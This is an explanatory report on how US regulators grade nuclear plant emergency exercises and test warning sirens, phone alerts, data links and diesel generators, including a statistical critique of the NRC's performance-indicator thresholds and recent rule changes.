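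The call at 10:05 failed because accuracy counts as well as speed. The communicator works from a form that the plant has agreed with the state and counties. It typically gives the class of emergency, the plant, the time of declaration, the wind, whether a release is taking place, any recommended protective action, and whether the event is a drill. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that an error in any scored entry made the whole notification a failure, even if officials did not need that entry to make a decision (NEI, 2018). It proposed that a plant could ask its state or county which of certain entries mattered, such as the date or the wind speed, and stop scoring the others. Staff would still have to critique and correct errors in those entries. This change would tie the score more closely to what protects people, but it would also raise the score even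 if staff filled in the form no more accurately than before.

The plant recommends a protective action, but the state or county decides what to order, and its officials may have good reasons to depart from the recommendation, such as a flooded road. They then sound sirens and broadcast instructions, or simulate doing so. In the following hours, county staff may open a center where evacuees are checked for contamination, or explain how they would direct traffic at a particular junction. FEMA and the participants agree beforehand which actions the participants will demonstrate and which they will only simulate or describe. A school or hospital may give its demonstration on another day.

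After the exercise, the plant's own evaluators hold a critique. In the example, they should find the false report of a release and ask why it happened. Perhaps the communicator confused a rise in radiation inside the building with a release outside it. If so, the form may need a clearer question, or the communicators may need more training. The plant enters the problem in its corrective action program, which tracks problems until they are fixed. The next drill should include the same kind of judgment.

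### Who grades what

NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff during an exercise and then review the plant's own critique. They normally leave the plant to correct the errors identified in its critique, but failing to identify an error can itself become an inspection finding. An operator can therefore make quite a few mistakes in an exercise without penalty if it identifies them afterward. Judging operators partly on how honestly they assess themselves makes sense because inspectors attend so few of a plant's drills.

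FEMA evaluates the state and local response and sorts faults into two levels. The more serious faults would leave people without adequate protection, and the responsible organization has 120 days to correct them, usually by demonstrating the task again. FEMA reports its conclusions to the NRC, which makes the final judgment on reasonable assurance for the plant and its surroundings together.

Mistakes can also arise between the plant and local officials, for example when the county misreads a correct message from the plant. Federal rules require an independent review of each plant's emergency program at least every 24 months, and the review must cover the plant's dealings with state and local governments. In NEI's *Implementing a 24-Month Frequency for Emergency Preparedness Program Reviews* (2019), the industry proposed monitoring those dealings between reviews by observing a drill. Under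 its test, the relationship is inadequate only if the plant gives late or inaccurate information and that information leads officials to a decision that does not fit actual conditions. The relationship therefore passes if the plant names the wrong town but a county official notices and corrects the error, though it might have been wiser to count that as a warning.

### The two indicators

Biennial exercises are too infrequent to reveal much about a plant between one inspection and the next. Since 2000, plants have therefore reported quarterly figures to the NRC, two of which concern people. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020), which took effect in January 2021, explains both. The first, Drill/Exercise Performance, counts the classifications, notifications and protective-action recommendations in the table above:

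Drill/Exercise Performance = (timely and accurate actions in the last eight quarters ÷ opportunities for such actions in the last eight quarters) × 100

The count includes real emergencies and the graded exercises. The plant may also include any other simulated emergency that it formally assesses, but it can't remove an opportunity afterwards because the crew did badly.

The second indicator, Emergency Response Organization Drill Participation, covers the plant's key responders, such as the emergency director and the people who estimate radiation doses:

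Drill Participation = (key members who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters ÷ all key members) × 100

The NRC assigns each result a color.

| Indicator | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill/Exercise Performance | 90% or more | Below 90% | Below 70% |
| Drill Participation | 80% or more | Below 80% | Below 60% |

Suppose a plant succeeds in 184 of 200 opportunities over two years. Its score is 92%, which is Green. Five more failures would lower it to 179 of 200, or 89.5%, which is White. If 66 of the plant's 80 key responders have taken part in a drill in that time, participation is 82.5%, also Green, although the other 14 have not practiced for at least two years.

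While an indicator is Green, the plant manages its own corrections and the NRC carries out only routine inspections. If the result is White, the NRC adds an inspection to check that the plant has found the cause and dealt with it. At Yellow, the NRC must be involved in the corrections and inspects the plant in more depth. Neither indicator has a Red band, which the NRC uses elsewhere for an unacceptable loss of safety margin. The NRC found no risk calculation tying a particular score to a mandatory shutdown, and it preferred to deal with a plant in such poor condition through inspectors and, if necessary, legal orders.

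The second indicator, participation, exists because a plant could easily satisfy the first, performance, with a small, well-rehearsed group. No rule requires a plant to rotate the people in its scored drills, and NRC staff pointed out that the same team could go through repeated "dress rehearsals" with a coach before performing for the record. The participation indicator makes that harder, because a drill counts toward participation only if its successes and failures also count toward performance. The industry resisted at first, partly because no regulation requires any particular person to take part in a drill, and some of the NRC's own inspectors thought that 80% was too generous to be meaningful. The NRC had no historical data on participation, so a group of NRC and industry experts agreed on the figure.

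### How much a Green score proves

The 90% threshold has a slightly firmer basis. The NRC looked at inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, estimated that each exercise had ten opportunities, and counted every opportunity as a success unless the inspectors had reported a problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. The true rate was probably lower, because any error that an inspector missed or thought too small to report counted as a success. The NRC then used the square root of the average success rate, 9.7 percentage points, as the standard deviation. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gave about 87%, which the NRC rounded up to 90%. Subtracting three gave 67%, which it rounded up to 70% for the Yellow threshold.

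The NRC conceded that this might not be mathematically rigorous. In fact, the square root of an average percentage says nothing about how much results vary by chance. The usual formula for the standard deviation of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of opportunities. For a single exercise with ten opportunities, this gives about 6 percentage points, so a threshold of 90% would be about one standard deviation below the average, as the NRC intended. But the indicator pools two years of drills. The NRC expected about 60 opportunities a year, and with 120 opportunities the standard deviation is:

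√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The threshold is therefore nearly four standard deviations below the average. Errors tend to cluster in a bad drill, so the real spread is wider, but a plant of average skill would still very rarely turn White by chance. A threshold this low also delays detection of a moderate decline. Under the same assumptions, a plant whose true success rate has fallen to 88% would still score Green about three times in ten.

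The figure of 60 opportunities is rough. The NRC assumed seven full-scale drills in two years with eight opportunities each, for a total of 56. It also assumed that six shifts of operators would each have two opportunities in training, twice a year, which makes 48 over two years, but the document gives 96. The corrected total is 104, or 52 a year, which is close enough to 60 that the error matters little.

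A more important limit is that the indicator scores each action separately, whereas people outside the plant depend on the whole sequence. If a plant performs each action correctly 92% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance (0.92^8) of completing all eight actions in our example without an error. At 90%, the chance is about 43%. Error-free drills would be more common if errors clustered in the same drills, and many errors would not change what the county does. Still, a Green plant may often make at least one mistake in a full exercise.

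A plant can also improve its score by holding more drills. The plant with 179 successes out of 200 would reach 189 out of 210, which is 90% and Green, with ten more successes in a row. NRC staff worried at first that this would make the number less meaningful, and discussed capping the number of opportunities. They decided against it because skill was the goal, and they had no other way to make a plant hold extra drills when its performance slipped. Their decision seems right for training, but it weakens the indicator as evidence, because staff who have just practiced ten times will probably do better on the eleventh, and a real accident may come when nobody has practiced for months.

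The industry's guidance on independent reviews is stricter than the NRC's thresholds. NEI proposed that a plant that wants to wait up to 24 months between reviews should hold the next one earlier if its performance score falls below 94% or its participation below 90%. The plant in our example would miss both marks, so under this proposal it should hold a review within six months, even though both of its NRC indicators would be Green.

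### Can the public contest an exercise?

When the rules were new, opponents of nuclear plants hoped to use bad exercise results to stop licenses. In 1982, the NRC amended its rules so that a licensing board, the panel that hears objections to a new plant, did not have to consider an exercise before deciding. The agency argued that exercises were part of the inspections that follow a hearing, that they were most useful shortly before a plant began to operate, and that hearings on the results would keep finished plants idle.

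The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled against the agency. The Atomic Energy Act gives people whose interests a license may affect the right to a hearing. The court reasoned that because the NRC relied on exercise results when deciding whether to grant a full-power license, it could not exclude them from that hearing. The court still allowed the NRC to limit these hearings to evidence of fundamental defects in a plan.

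The first major test of the ruling was the Shoreham plant on Long Island, whose evacuation plan was one of Lee Clarke's examples of a fantasy document. Suffolk County had concluded in 1983 that a safe and timely evacuation was impossible, and both the county and New York State refused to take part in planning. The owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote its own offsite plan, in which its employees would do jobs such as directing traffic. FEMA evaluated an exercise of that plan on February 13, 1986. FEMA's regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned soon afterwards, when his superiors wanted him to remove from the report a statement that the exercise could not give reasonable assurance without the governments' participation.

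The county, the state and a nearby town then contested the exercise before NRC licensing boards and won much of their case. One board decided that the exercise had left out too much of the plan to count as a full exercise. Another found that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws. Controllers had simulated two blocked roads, one involving a gravel truck and the other an overturned fuel truck, and the company's staff had been slow to pass the information along and respond. An NRC appeal board later narrowed the definition of a fundamental flaw to a failure of an essential part of the plan that requires a significant revision of the plan to fix. Under this definition, a mistake that ordinary retraining can correct does not block a license.

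The company held another exercise in June 1988. That September, a licensing board removed the governments from the case for refusing to hand over information, and in April 1989 the NRC granted a full-power license. By then, the company had agreed with the state to close Shoreham, and the plant never operated commercially. The litigation exposed weaknesses that a friendly evaluator might have overlooked, but the plant's fate depended on the governments' refusal to cooperate, which no exercise could have changed.

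The 1984 ruling also does little for people who live near a plant that already has a license. They can petition the NRC to act against the plant, but a poor biennial exercise gives them no right to a hearing, and the NRC does not make a new finding on emergency preparedness when it renews a license. For new plants, a final rule sets strict deadlines for hearings and decisions in contested cases announced on or after December 3, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Opponents will keep their right to a hearing but may have less time to study exercise results.

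### Critics and the NRC's reply

Critics say the grading measures whether people follow a procedure but not whether the procedure would protect anyone. James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA, made the best-known version of this criticism in a 2003 review for New York State of the plans around Indian Point. He concluded that planners had designed them to comply with regulations rather than starting from a strategy for protecting people from radiation. Planners assumed that the public would obey official instructions, but many people would do whatever seemed best for their families. The exercises relied on the same assumption, so a good grade could not show that the plans would work. The four counties closest to the plant declined to certify their preparations that year.

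FEMA nevertheless found reasonable assurance at Indian Point in July 2003, and the NRC agreed. The NRC held that even a terrorist attack would not cause a larger or faster release than the plans already covered.

In 2013, after Fukushima had renewed interest in the ten-mile zone, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the NRC find out how people living beyond ten miles would react to an accident, since their cars could block the way for people closer in. The NRC replied that its studies already allowed for 20% of the people in the surrounding area leaving without an order, and that its research supported this figure. This answer is reasonable if the figure is right, but exercises can't test it because residents don't evacuate during them.

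The NRC has a better answer to the narrower charge that it grades paperwork. Before 2000, inspectors judged a plant mainly by watching one exercise every two years. The NRC argues that the two indicators together support a much stronger statement, that at least 80% of the key responders take part in drills and that they succeed at least 90% of the time in the most important tasks. When the NRC compared the performance indicator with its records from the 1990s, the plants with low scores were generally the ones it already thought were getting worse. This is some evidence that the indicator reflects real differences between plants, although the NRC's earlier opinions also came from watching exercises.

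The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A high score is good evidence that a plant will recognize an accident and tell the county promptly, but neither indicator measures whether the county could evacuate people in time.

### Performance-based preparedness

The NRC has looked for ways to judge emergency programs more by results and less by the content of their plans. Its *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Oversight of Radiological Emergency Response Programs* (2015) describes how this might work for offsite response organizations. Regulators would set measurable targets for drills and exercises and would review an organization's plans and training only if it missed those targets. The more important a task was to public safety, the more often an organization would have to demonstrate it, unless the demonstration was very costly. Regulators would also measure the total time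 officials took to decide on a protective action and notify the public. Evacuation and sheltering would need indirect indicators because residents can't be ordered to leave town for an exercise.

This would have answered part of Witt's criticism. The report found the idea feasible and noted that it might also fit better with planning for floods and other disasters. It listed "resource neutrality" among the qualities a new system should have, but concluded that this one would probably need more resources than the government was then spending.

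In 2023, after several years of argument, the NRC adopted section 50.160, which operators of small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain other facilities may choose instead of the 16 standards. Operators that choose it must show in drills and exercises that they can carry out the main emergency functions, including classification, protective action and communication, and must measure their performance against objectives they set. The section does not require an exercise every two years.

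The rule also replaces the ten-mile zone with one that depends on the reactor. The zone must include the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem of radiation over 96 hours, if people there would need prompt protective action. One rem is roughly what an average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. For a very small reactor, the zone might end at the site fence. The rules would then require no dedicated offsite radiological plan, and FEMA would have none to evaluate. NRC Commissioner Jeff Baran voted against the rule for this reason. Supporters reply that local governments plan for chemical spills and fires without a special zone around every factory, and that a small reactor should be treated the same way if it could do no more harm.

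"Performance-based" therefore covers two different changes. Under the 2015 scheme, offsite bodies would have had to demonstrate more, at a higher cost. Under Section 50.160, operators have to demonstrate results, but the surrounding communities may no longer have to demonstrate anything. The NRC expected Section 50.160 to save money. Morgan Lewis' *From Prescriptive To Performance-Based*, a law firm's summary of the 2022 draft, gives an estimate of $8 million to $14.9 million in savings for the industry and the agency. Whether the smaller zones are safe depends on the dose calculations for each design, and most of these reactors have little or no operating experience to check those calculations against.

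### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency has since issued guidance, final rules and proposals, but so far the changes to emergency exercises at existing plants have been modest.

The NRC's September 2025 guide describes an acceptable way to justify independent reviews of a plant's emergency program every 24 months instead of the usual 12. This does not change the schedule for exercises, which were already on a two-year cycle. The guide also accepts an industry method that allows some emergency staff to respond remotely. A timed call-out drill for those staff would have to test their home internet connections instead of their drive to the plant.

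Other decisions are final but affect exercises less directly. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the agency had completed Part 53, a separate licensing framework for advanced reactors. The rule leaves the biennial exercises at existing plants in place. The NRC has also revised the oversight program that includes the two drill indicators. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* lists that program among the agency's overhauls in the months before June 2026. The thresholds above are as of January 2021, so anyone judging a plant's current score should check them against the revised program.

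The largest change is still a proposal, part of a package that the NRC (2026) announced on July 1, 2026, and opened to public comment for 45 days. It would make performance-based emergency planning available to every type of reactor, including large ones now operating, with planning zones fitted to each facility. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the text of the proposal, describes the aim as a "more risk-informed approach" that would remove detailed requirements that matter less to safety, while the test of reasonable assurance would remain.

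According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the package would open section 50.160 to all applicants and license holders. It would also allow more flexibility in the exercises new plants hold before they start operating and in changes to emergency plans. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the commissioners might review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Until they adopt one, large plants remain under Appendix E, with an exercise every two years and an emergency planning zone of about ten miles.

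If the proposal becomes final in this form, the operator of a large plant could ask for a smaller zone based on its own dose calculations. A county outside the new zone might then stop rehearsing for an accident at that plant. Power Magazine reports that the NRC still wants to be able to extend a response beyond the zone if conditions require it. At Three Mile Island, county officials had a weekend to extend their response to an area where they had no plan.

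## How does the NRC check sirens, notification links and backup equipment?

The drill indicators show how quickly and accurately a plant's staff tell the county about an accident. The county then needs working sirens or phone alerts to warn the public, the NRC needs a working link to the plant, and the plant needs electricity to cool the reactor. To check this equipment, the NRC relies on surveillance tests, indicators that summarize some of the test results, and a requirement that plants report serious losses of function.

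### The public warning chain

The alert and notification system consists of the sirens, broadcasts and phone alerts that warn people near a plant. An alert gets people's attention, and a notification tells them what to do. At a plant with sirens, county officials sound them after deciding on a protective action, and residents then turn on a radio or television for instructions. The plant usually maintains the sirens and local authorities activate them, according to the NRC. A siren may therefore stay silent because the plant maintained it poorly or because someone in the county's control room made a mistake, and a hardware check covers only the plant's maintenance.

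FEMA judges whether the warning system's design is good enough, and its *National REP Conference Briefing* (2024) lists the objectives. Officials must be able to send both an alert and a message throughout the ten-mile zone within 15 minutes, and the first warning must reach essentially everyone within five miles. People farther out who miss it should get a warning within 45 minutes. Planners must document the reasons for any exception, such as boats on a large lake or hikers on remote trails. The 15 minutes start when officials decide to act, so they are in addition to the plant's own time limits.

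Since 2011, Appendix E has also required a backup means of alerting, which may be slower than the primary one. FEMA expects the plan to cover every way the primary system could fail, including total failure. It recommends a goal of 45 minutes for backup alerting. A common backup is route alerting, in which police officers or firefighters drive set routes and announce the warning over loudspeakers. It needs no special electronics, but it takes crews and vehicles away from other work, and a storm that knocks out the sirens may also block the roads.

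Some counties now use phone alerts as their primary system. They send the alerts through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a federal system that passes messages from authorized officials to mobile phones, radio, television and weather radios. The table uses the test intervals in FEMA's briefing.

| Part of the system | Who usually tests it | How often | What the test can miss |
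|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens | The plant, with local authorities | Monthly, quarterly and yearly | Whether people indoors can hear them |
| IPAWS | The state or local body that sends the alerts | A practice message every month and a phone alert every year | Whether people have their phones on and nearby |
| Special home radios and automatic phone calls | The plant or local authorities | Yearly | Whether residents have unplugged the radio or changed their number |
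| Route alerting | Local police or fire crews | Every two years | Whether enough crews are free in a real emergency |
| The backup system as a whole | State and local bodies, with FEMA evaluating | Once in each eight-year exercise cycle | Faults that develop in the years between |

Some tests check much more of the alert system than others. In a silent test, a siren's electronics respond to a signal but the horn makes no sound. A growl test sounds the siren briefly, and only a full test runs it at normal volume for the normal time. Operators prefer silent tests for routine use because frequent noise annoys the neighbors and may teach them to ignore the sirens. But a silent test does not show whether something, such as a bird's nest, is blocking the horn. The monthly IPAWS message goes to a closed test system, so it shows that county staff can log in and write an alert but does not check whether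 phones receive it.

### Measuring siren reliability

For more than 20 years, the NRC summarized siren tests in a third emergency-preparedness indicator, alongside the two for drills:

Siren reliability = (successful siren tests in the last four quarters ÷ all siren tests in the last four quarters) × 100

A result of 94% or more was Green, one from 90% to just under 94% was White, and one below 90% was Yellow. Suppose a plant has 100 sirens and tests each one 26 times a year, for a total of 2,600 tests. If 160 tests fail, the score is 2,440 ÷ 2,600, or 93.8%, which is White. With 156 failures, the score would be exactly 94%, which is Green.

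The score depends on the total number of failures, not on where they happen. A siren that fails all year adds 26 failures, and the plant still scores 99%. If six sirens fail all year, the score falls no lower than 94%. People near those six would have no working siren, while the same 156 failures spread evenly over the zone would leave each siren working about 94% of the time. The formula also gives a siren in a crowded town the same weight as one beside a few farms.

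A siren failure that is repaired before the next test doesn't affect the score. If a storm cut power to 60 sirens the day after a test and crews restored it before the next one, the plant could still report 100%. The NRC knew about this gap and thought availability, the share of time a siren can work, would be a better measure. It kept the test average because FEMA's guidance used that average and the flaw seemed too minor to justify changing federal guidance.

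Plants had been reporting their results to FEMA in several different ways. If a siren fails one of its 26 tests and is repaired the same day, the share of tests passed is 25 ÷ 26, or 96.2%. Counting only the day of the failed test as lost gives 99.7%, while counting the whole two weeks since the last good test gives 96.2% again. The siren was probably broken for some of those two weeks, on average about half, and counting seven lost days gives 98.1%. The NRC called this half-interval method statistically correct but did not know of any emergency-preparedness program that used it for sirens.

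The NRC based the thresholds on a small set of these mixed figures, three years of data from each of 20 plants, with an average of 98%. FEMA considered anything below 90% unacceptable, so the NRC set the Yellow threshold there and the White threshold at 94%, midway between 90% and the average. Only one of the 60 yearly results would have been White, and none would have been Yellow. Some people outside the agency objected that an indicator that almost never showed a problem would never prompt any action. The NRC answered that an important function deserves measuring even when the industry performs it well. That is a fair defense, since maintenance might get worse if nobody checked, but a Green result was little help in telling which of two plants had the better sirens.

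Plants also collected the data themselves. NRC's *Performance Indicators Clarifying Notes* say that inspectors found discrepancies in the siren data from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, examined the data and rated the indicator White. According to the same notes, two neighboring plants in Wisconsin, Kewaunee and Point Beach, each reported on about half of the sirens in a zone they shared, so a resident would have needed both scores to know how reliable the whole system was.

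### Why the NRC retired the siren indicator

The indicator had no data once a plant stopped using sirens. In *Recommendation for Approval to Retire the Reactor Oversight Process Performance Indicator* (SECY-23-0010), the head of the NRC's staff proposed that the commissioners retire it (Dorman, 2023). Dorman expected all the offsite organizations to adopt IPAWS as their primary system eventually. Commissioner Wright (2023), in *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, counted eight facilities that had already replaced their sirens with IPAWS.

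NEI's *Proposal to Replace the ANS PI with an ERFER PI* (2021) traces the idea to a 2019 suggestion by NRC staff, on which the commissioners had not yet voted. The reporting system would not accept a blank siren score, and by 2021 the NRC and the industry were looking for ways around this. NEI argued that the money would be better spent on programming a new indicator.

Dorman gave the commissioners three options: keep the siren indicator until its data ran out, retire it without a replacement, or replace it with a measure of emergency facilities and equipment. Dorman recommended replacing it. Retiring it without a replacement would have saved inspectors the most work, but it would have left the NRC with no indicator of how well a plant's emergency-preparedness staff maintain their equipment.

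All four commissioners approved the change (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2023), and Herrera announced the decision in *Staff Requirements* on September 1, 2023. Crowell came closest to objecting. In *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, he warned that some tribal nations have little or no access to the technology that IPAWS uses, and that some communities of faith may not allow it. He also expected a few states to keep their sirens. He supported the change on the understanding that inspectors would keep checking the warning systems themselves.

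The change then took more than a year. The NRC staff finished developing the new indicator in March 2024 and ran a pilot. The NRC then scheduled the indicator for the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). The NRC's *Archived FAQs* list it among the changes in Revision 8 of the industry's reporting guideline.

### How well do phone alerts reach people?

Unlike a siren, a phone alert carries instructions, and it can wake people in well-insulated houses who would not hear a siren half a mile away. According to FEMA's briefing, IPAWS was available between 98.9% and 99.9% of the time, above the 94% benchmark for sirens, and about 90% of phones received national test alerts in less than 15 seconds.

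But the comparison with 94% makes IPAWS look more reliable than it is. Siren failures are usually scattered, so most of a zone still gets a warning when a few sirens break, but a failure in a central system can stop alerts to every phone at once. Availability of 98.9% allows about 96 hours of downtime a year, during which nobody in the zone would get a phone alert.

Availability also doesn't measure how many people receive an alert. Suppose 95% of the phones in a zone receive an alert within 15 minutes, and 80% of residents are near a phone that is switched on. The alert would reach about 76% of residents directly (0.95 × 0.80), even if the central system never failed. Relatives and neighbors would tell some of the others, but FEMA's objective is essentially 100%, so the plan needs another way to reach the rest.

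FEMA itself raised several of these problems, including congested networks, internet failures and people who opt out of alerts. Its reviewers also compare local literacy with the national rate, because people who cannot read cannot understand a text warning. Where the local rate is lower, they may ask for extra measures. The briefing also recommends sending warnings by several routes at once instead of waiting for one to fail. This is sensible, because officials often cannot tell in the first few minutes how many people a warning has missed.

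### What the replacement counts

The new indicator covers two facilities. Engineers in the technical support center, which is at the plant, advise the control room. Managers in the emergency operations facility, which may be some distance away, direct the wider response and deal with the state and counties. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Frequently Asked Question 22-01* (2022) defines an occurrence as a failure of either facility, or of necessary equipment, that meets all of these conditions:

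- It prevents staff from performing one of the most important emergency functions, such as estimating radiation doses or notifying the authorities.
- It lasts more than 168 hours (seven days) without a break, starting from the time of discovery.
- The plant has not put a substitute in place.

One occurrence in a quarter makes the indicator White, and three make it Yellow. The NRC and NEI set these thresholds by professional judgment. NEI's proposal from the year before had no Yellow threshold.

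A fault that only makes a function slower or less accurate does not count. A substitute may be worse than the normal equipment as long as it can still perform the function. If the computer that estimates doses breaks and staff can do the calculation by hand, the plant reports zero. That seems reasonable for a short outage, but a plant could rely on slow substitutes for months and keep a perfect score.

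Starting the count at discovery creates another gap. Suppose a dose computer fails on March 1, nobody notices until March 20, and technicians repair it on March 26. The plant has gone 25 days without it, but the outage does not count because only six days have passed since discovery. A plant that rarely checks its equipment might look better than one that checks every day but waits eight days for a spare part. The industry's scheme for 24-month program reviews is stricter, since a similar outage of more than 24 hours brings the next review forward.

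The new indicator also reveals much less about trends. The plant in our siren example generated 2,600 results a year, and its managers would have seen a fall from 99% to 96% as a warning even though both scores were Green. Under the new indicator, most plants will report zero in most quarters, and a plant whose maintenance is slowly getting worse will report zero until something important stays broken for a week. Inspectors used to check two years of siren tests, and would now typically read between two and five reports of equipment problems. Dorman counted this lighter workload as an advantage.

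The indicator does not cover sirens or phone alerts, so it does not replace the siren score as a measure of public warning. NRC staff said at a January 2025 meeting that it shows how well the emergency-preparedness staff maintain the two facilities, and that other parts of the oversight program cover equipment maintained by other departments (Benney, 2025, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*). For the warning system, the NRC now depends on inspectors, who compare a plant's upkeep with the design that FEMA approved. They can notice problems that don't show up in a percentage, such as a single siren that never sounds, but the public no longer gets a quarterly figure.

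### Telephones and data links

During the accident at Three Mile Island, plant staff read instrument values to the NRC over the telephone. According to the NRC's *Emergency Response Data System*, passing on the readings and checking doubtful ones took too long, errors were common, and the calls occupied experts whom the plant needed for other work. An incorrect value could have led the NRC's specialists to work on a problem that did not exist, and the agency might then have given state officials bad advice.

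Nuclear plants use a telephone link called the Emergency Notification System to report abnormal events to the NRC's operations center and keep it informed (NEI, 2013). Appendix E requires monthly tests of the plant's links to the NRC and to the state and local governments in the ten-mile zone. It also requires backup power for the plant's communications, because a telephone on the same power supply as the reactor pumps may fail when they do.

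The Emergency Response Data System, which the NRC first installed in 1991 and 1992, now carries most of the numerical data. A plant must activate it as soon as possible after declaring an Alert or a higher emergency level, and always within one hour. The plant's computer then sends readings every 15 seconds on the condition of the reactor and its cooling system, the containment building, radiation levels and the weather. The NRC needs these readings to judge whether the plant's advice to the public is sound. States can also receive the data.

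Each value comes with a quality code, so the NRC can see when a sensor is suspect. The message also includes a checksum, a total that the receiving computer recalculates to check whether any data changed in transit. Neither precaution can catch a sensor that gives wrong readings but appears to work. The system treats each reactor separately, so a plant with three reactors needs three data streams.

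Someone at the plant has to start the link, because the NRC cannot open it from its own end. If the NRC's computer doesn't respond, the plant's system tries again every minute, and after more than five minutes plant staff should contact the NRC directly. The NRC tests the connection with every operating plant each quarter. These tests show that data can pass between the two computers, but because they are arranged in advance, they don't show whether busy control room staff will remember to switch the system on, which a drill tests better.

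### The duty to report a major loss

Federal rules also require a plant to tell the NRC, within eight hours, about a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency, communicate with the outside or support the offsite response. This requirement covers some events that the siren indicator did not count. Under section 3.2.13 of NUREG-1022, the NRC's reporting guide, a plant should report any failure that leaves the primary warning system unable to alert a large part of the zone's population for more than an hour, even if it happens between tests.

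For years the guide did not define "a large part", and each plant used its own judgment. In 2014 the NRC accepted an industry definition of about 25% of the zone's population. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)* point out that this may differ from 25% of the sirens, since a few sirens may serve most of the people. Under this definition, a plant in a zone of 100,000 residents would have to repair a fault that cuts off 24,000 of them, but would not need to report it. The NRC reasoned that it does not need to act immediately on a smaller failure. That may be true, but the affected residents would probably consider the failure major.

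The industry's guidance also bases reporting of the other losses on whether a capability is completely lost. For example, a plant may have several instruments that can each show that a particular emergency has begun. If all but one fail, the plant does not have to report a major loss, because it can still declare the emergency, perhaps after a delay while someone takes a sample by hand. Planned maintenance needs no report if it takes 24 hours or less, even without a substitute. Longer maintenance needs no report if the plant has a substitute in place and restores the capability within 72 hours of starting work.

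### Testing emergency diesel generators

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and most plants need electric pumps to carry that heat away. The grid normally powers these pumps. If it fails, emergency diesel generators start automatically. A typical reactor has two, and either one can run enough equipment to keep the fuel safe.

The technical specifications in a plant's license set out the surveillance tests. Under the NRC's standard version, staff start each generator about once a month, check its voltage and frequency, and connect it to the grid at close to full load for at least an hour. About every six months, they also check that it starts within the required time, typically ten seconds. During refueling, every 18 to 24 months, they simulate a loss of grid power to check that the generator starts automatically and powers the emergency equipment in the right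 order. They also run it for 24 hours, partly above its normal rating. Every ten years, they start all the generators together to check that none interferes with another. Many plants now set these intervals themselves under an NRC-approved program.

The monthly test is the most frequent and the least demanding. Staff know when it is coming, so they can warm and lubricate the engine first, and they load the generator gradually. In a real blackout, the generator would have to start without warning and power large motors within seconds. Repeated monthly passes are good evidence that the engine runs, but weaker evidence that the switches and relays connecting it to the pumps work.

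Since 1988, the NRC has required every plant to be able to withstand a station blackout, the loss of both the grid and the emergency generators, for a fixed number of hours. That number depends partly on how reliable the generators are. The NRC's guidance sets a target for them to start and run under load successfully 95% or 97.5% of the time. Under an industry scheme for the 95% target, a plant investigates if its generators fail on 3 of the last 20 demands, 5 of the last 50 or 8 of the last 100.

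A short test record is weak evidence of generator reliability, just as it was weak evidence for emergency exercises. If the generators' true failure rate is 10%, twice what the target allows, they have about a 68% chance of failing no more than twice in 20 demands, which would not trigger an investigation based on the 20-demand count. Over 100 demands, the chance of staying below the limit falls to about 21%. A plant that tests each of its two generators monthly needs just over four years to collect 100 results.

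Measured reliability has generally been better than the targets. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) estimated that a generator fails to start about 0.5% of the time and fails to take its load and run for the first hour about 0.3% of the time. After that, the chance of a breakdown is a little under 0.1% per hour. Together, these figures give a nearly 3% chance of failure during a 24-hour blackout. The generator is also out of service for testing or maintenance a little over 1% of the time. Most of the data came from tests, so the figures describe performance in a real emergency only if the tests are realistic.

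The NRC tracks backup generators through the Mitigating System Performance Index, which is separate from the emergency-preparedness indicators. The index combines failures and time out of service, and gives more weight to equipment whose loss would add more to the risk of reactor damage at that plant. It is better in this respect than the siren score, which treated every siren alike.

### How long a hidden fault lasts

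The value of frequent testing is easy to estimate. Suppose that hidden faults occur at a steady rate of λ per hour, that staff test the generator every T hours, and that each test finds any fault, which they then repair at once. If t hours have passed since the last test, the chance that the generator is already broken is about λt, as long as this number is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. The average over the whole interval is the generator's unavailability, the share of time it would not work if needed:

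average unavailability ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The chance of a fault in any interval is λT, and a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. The NRC called this same half-interval rule statistically correct for sirens.

If the fault rate λ is 0.00001 per hour, or one fault in about 11 years, and the test interval T is a month (about 730 hours), the generator is unavailable 0.00001 × 730 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the generator is unavailable about 4% of the time. The approximation λT/2 overstates unavailability when the interval is very long. For equipment that staff test only once in eight years, like some backup warning systems, it gives 35%, while the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), gives about 28%. Police cars and loudspeakers are unavailable less of the time because officers use them every day and notice when they break.

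The formula suggests that plants should test as often as possible, but a test may itself put the generator out of action for a while. If each test makes it unavailable for two hours, the total is λT/2 + 2/T:

| Time between tests | Hidden faults | Out of service for tests | Total unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.08% | 1.19% | 1.27% |
| One month | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.64% |
| Three months | 1.10% | 0.09% | 1.19% |
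| One year | 4.38% | 0.02% | 4.40% |

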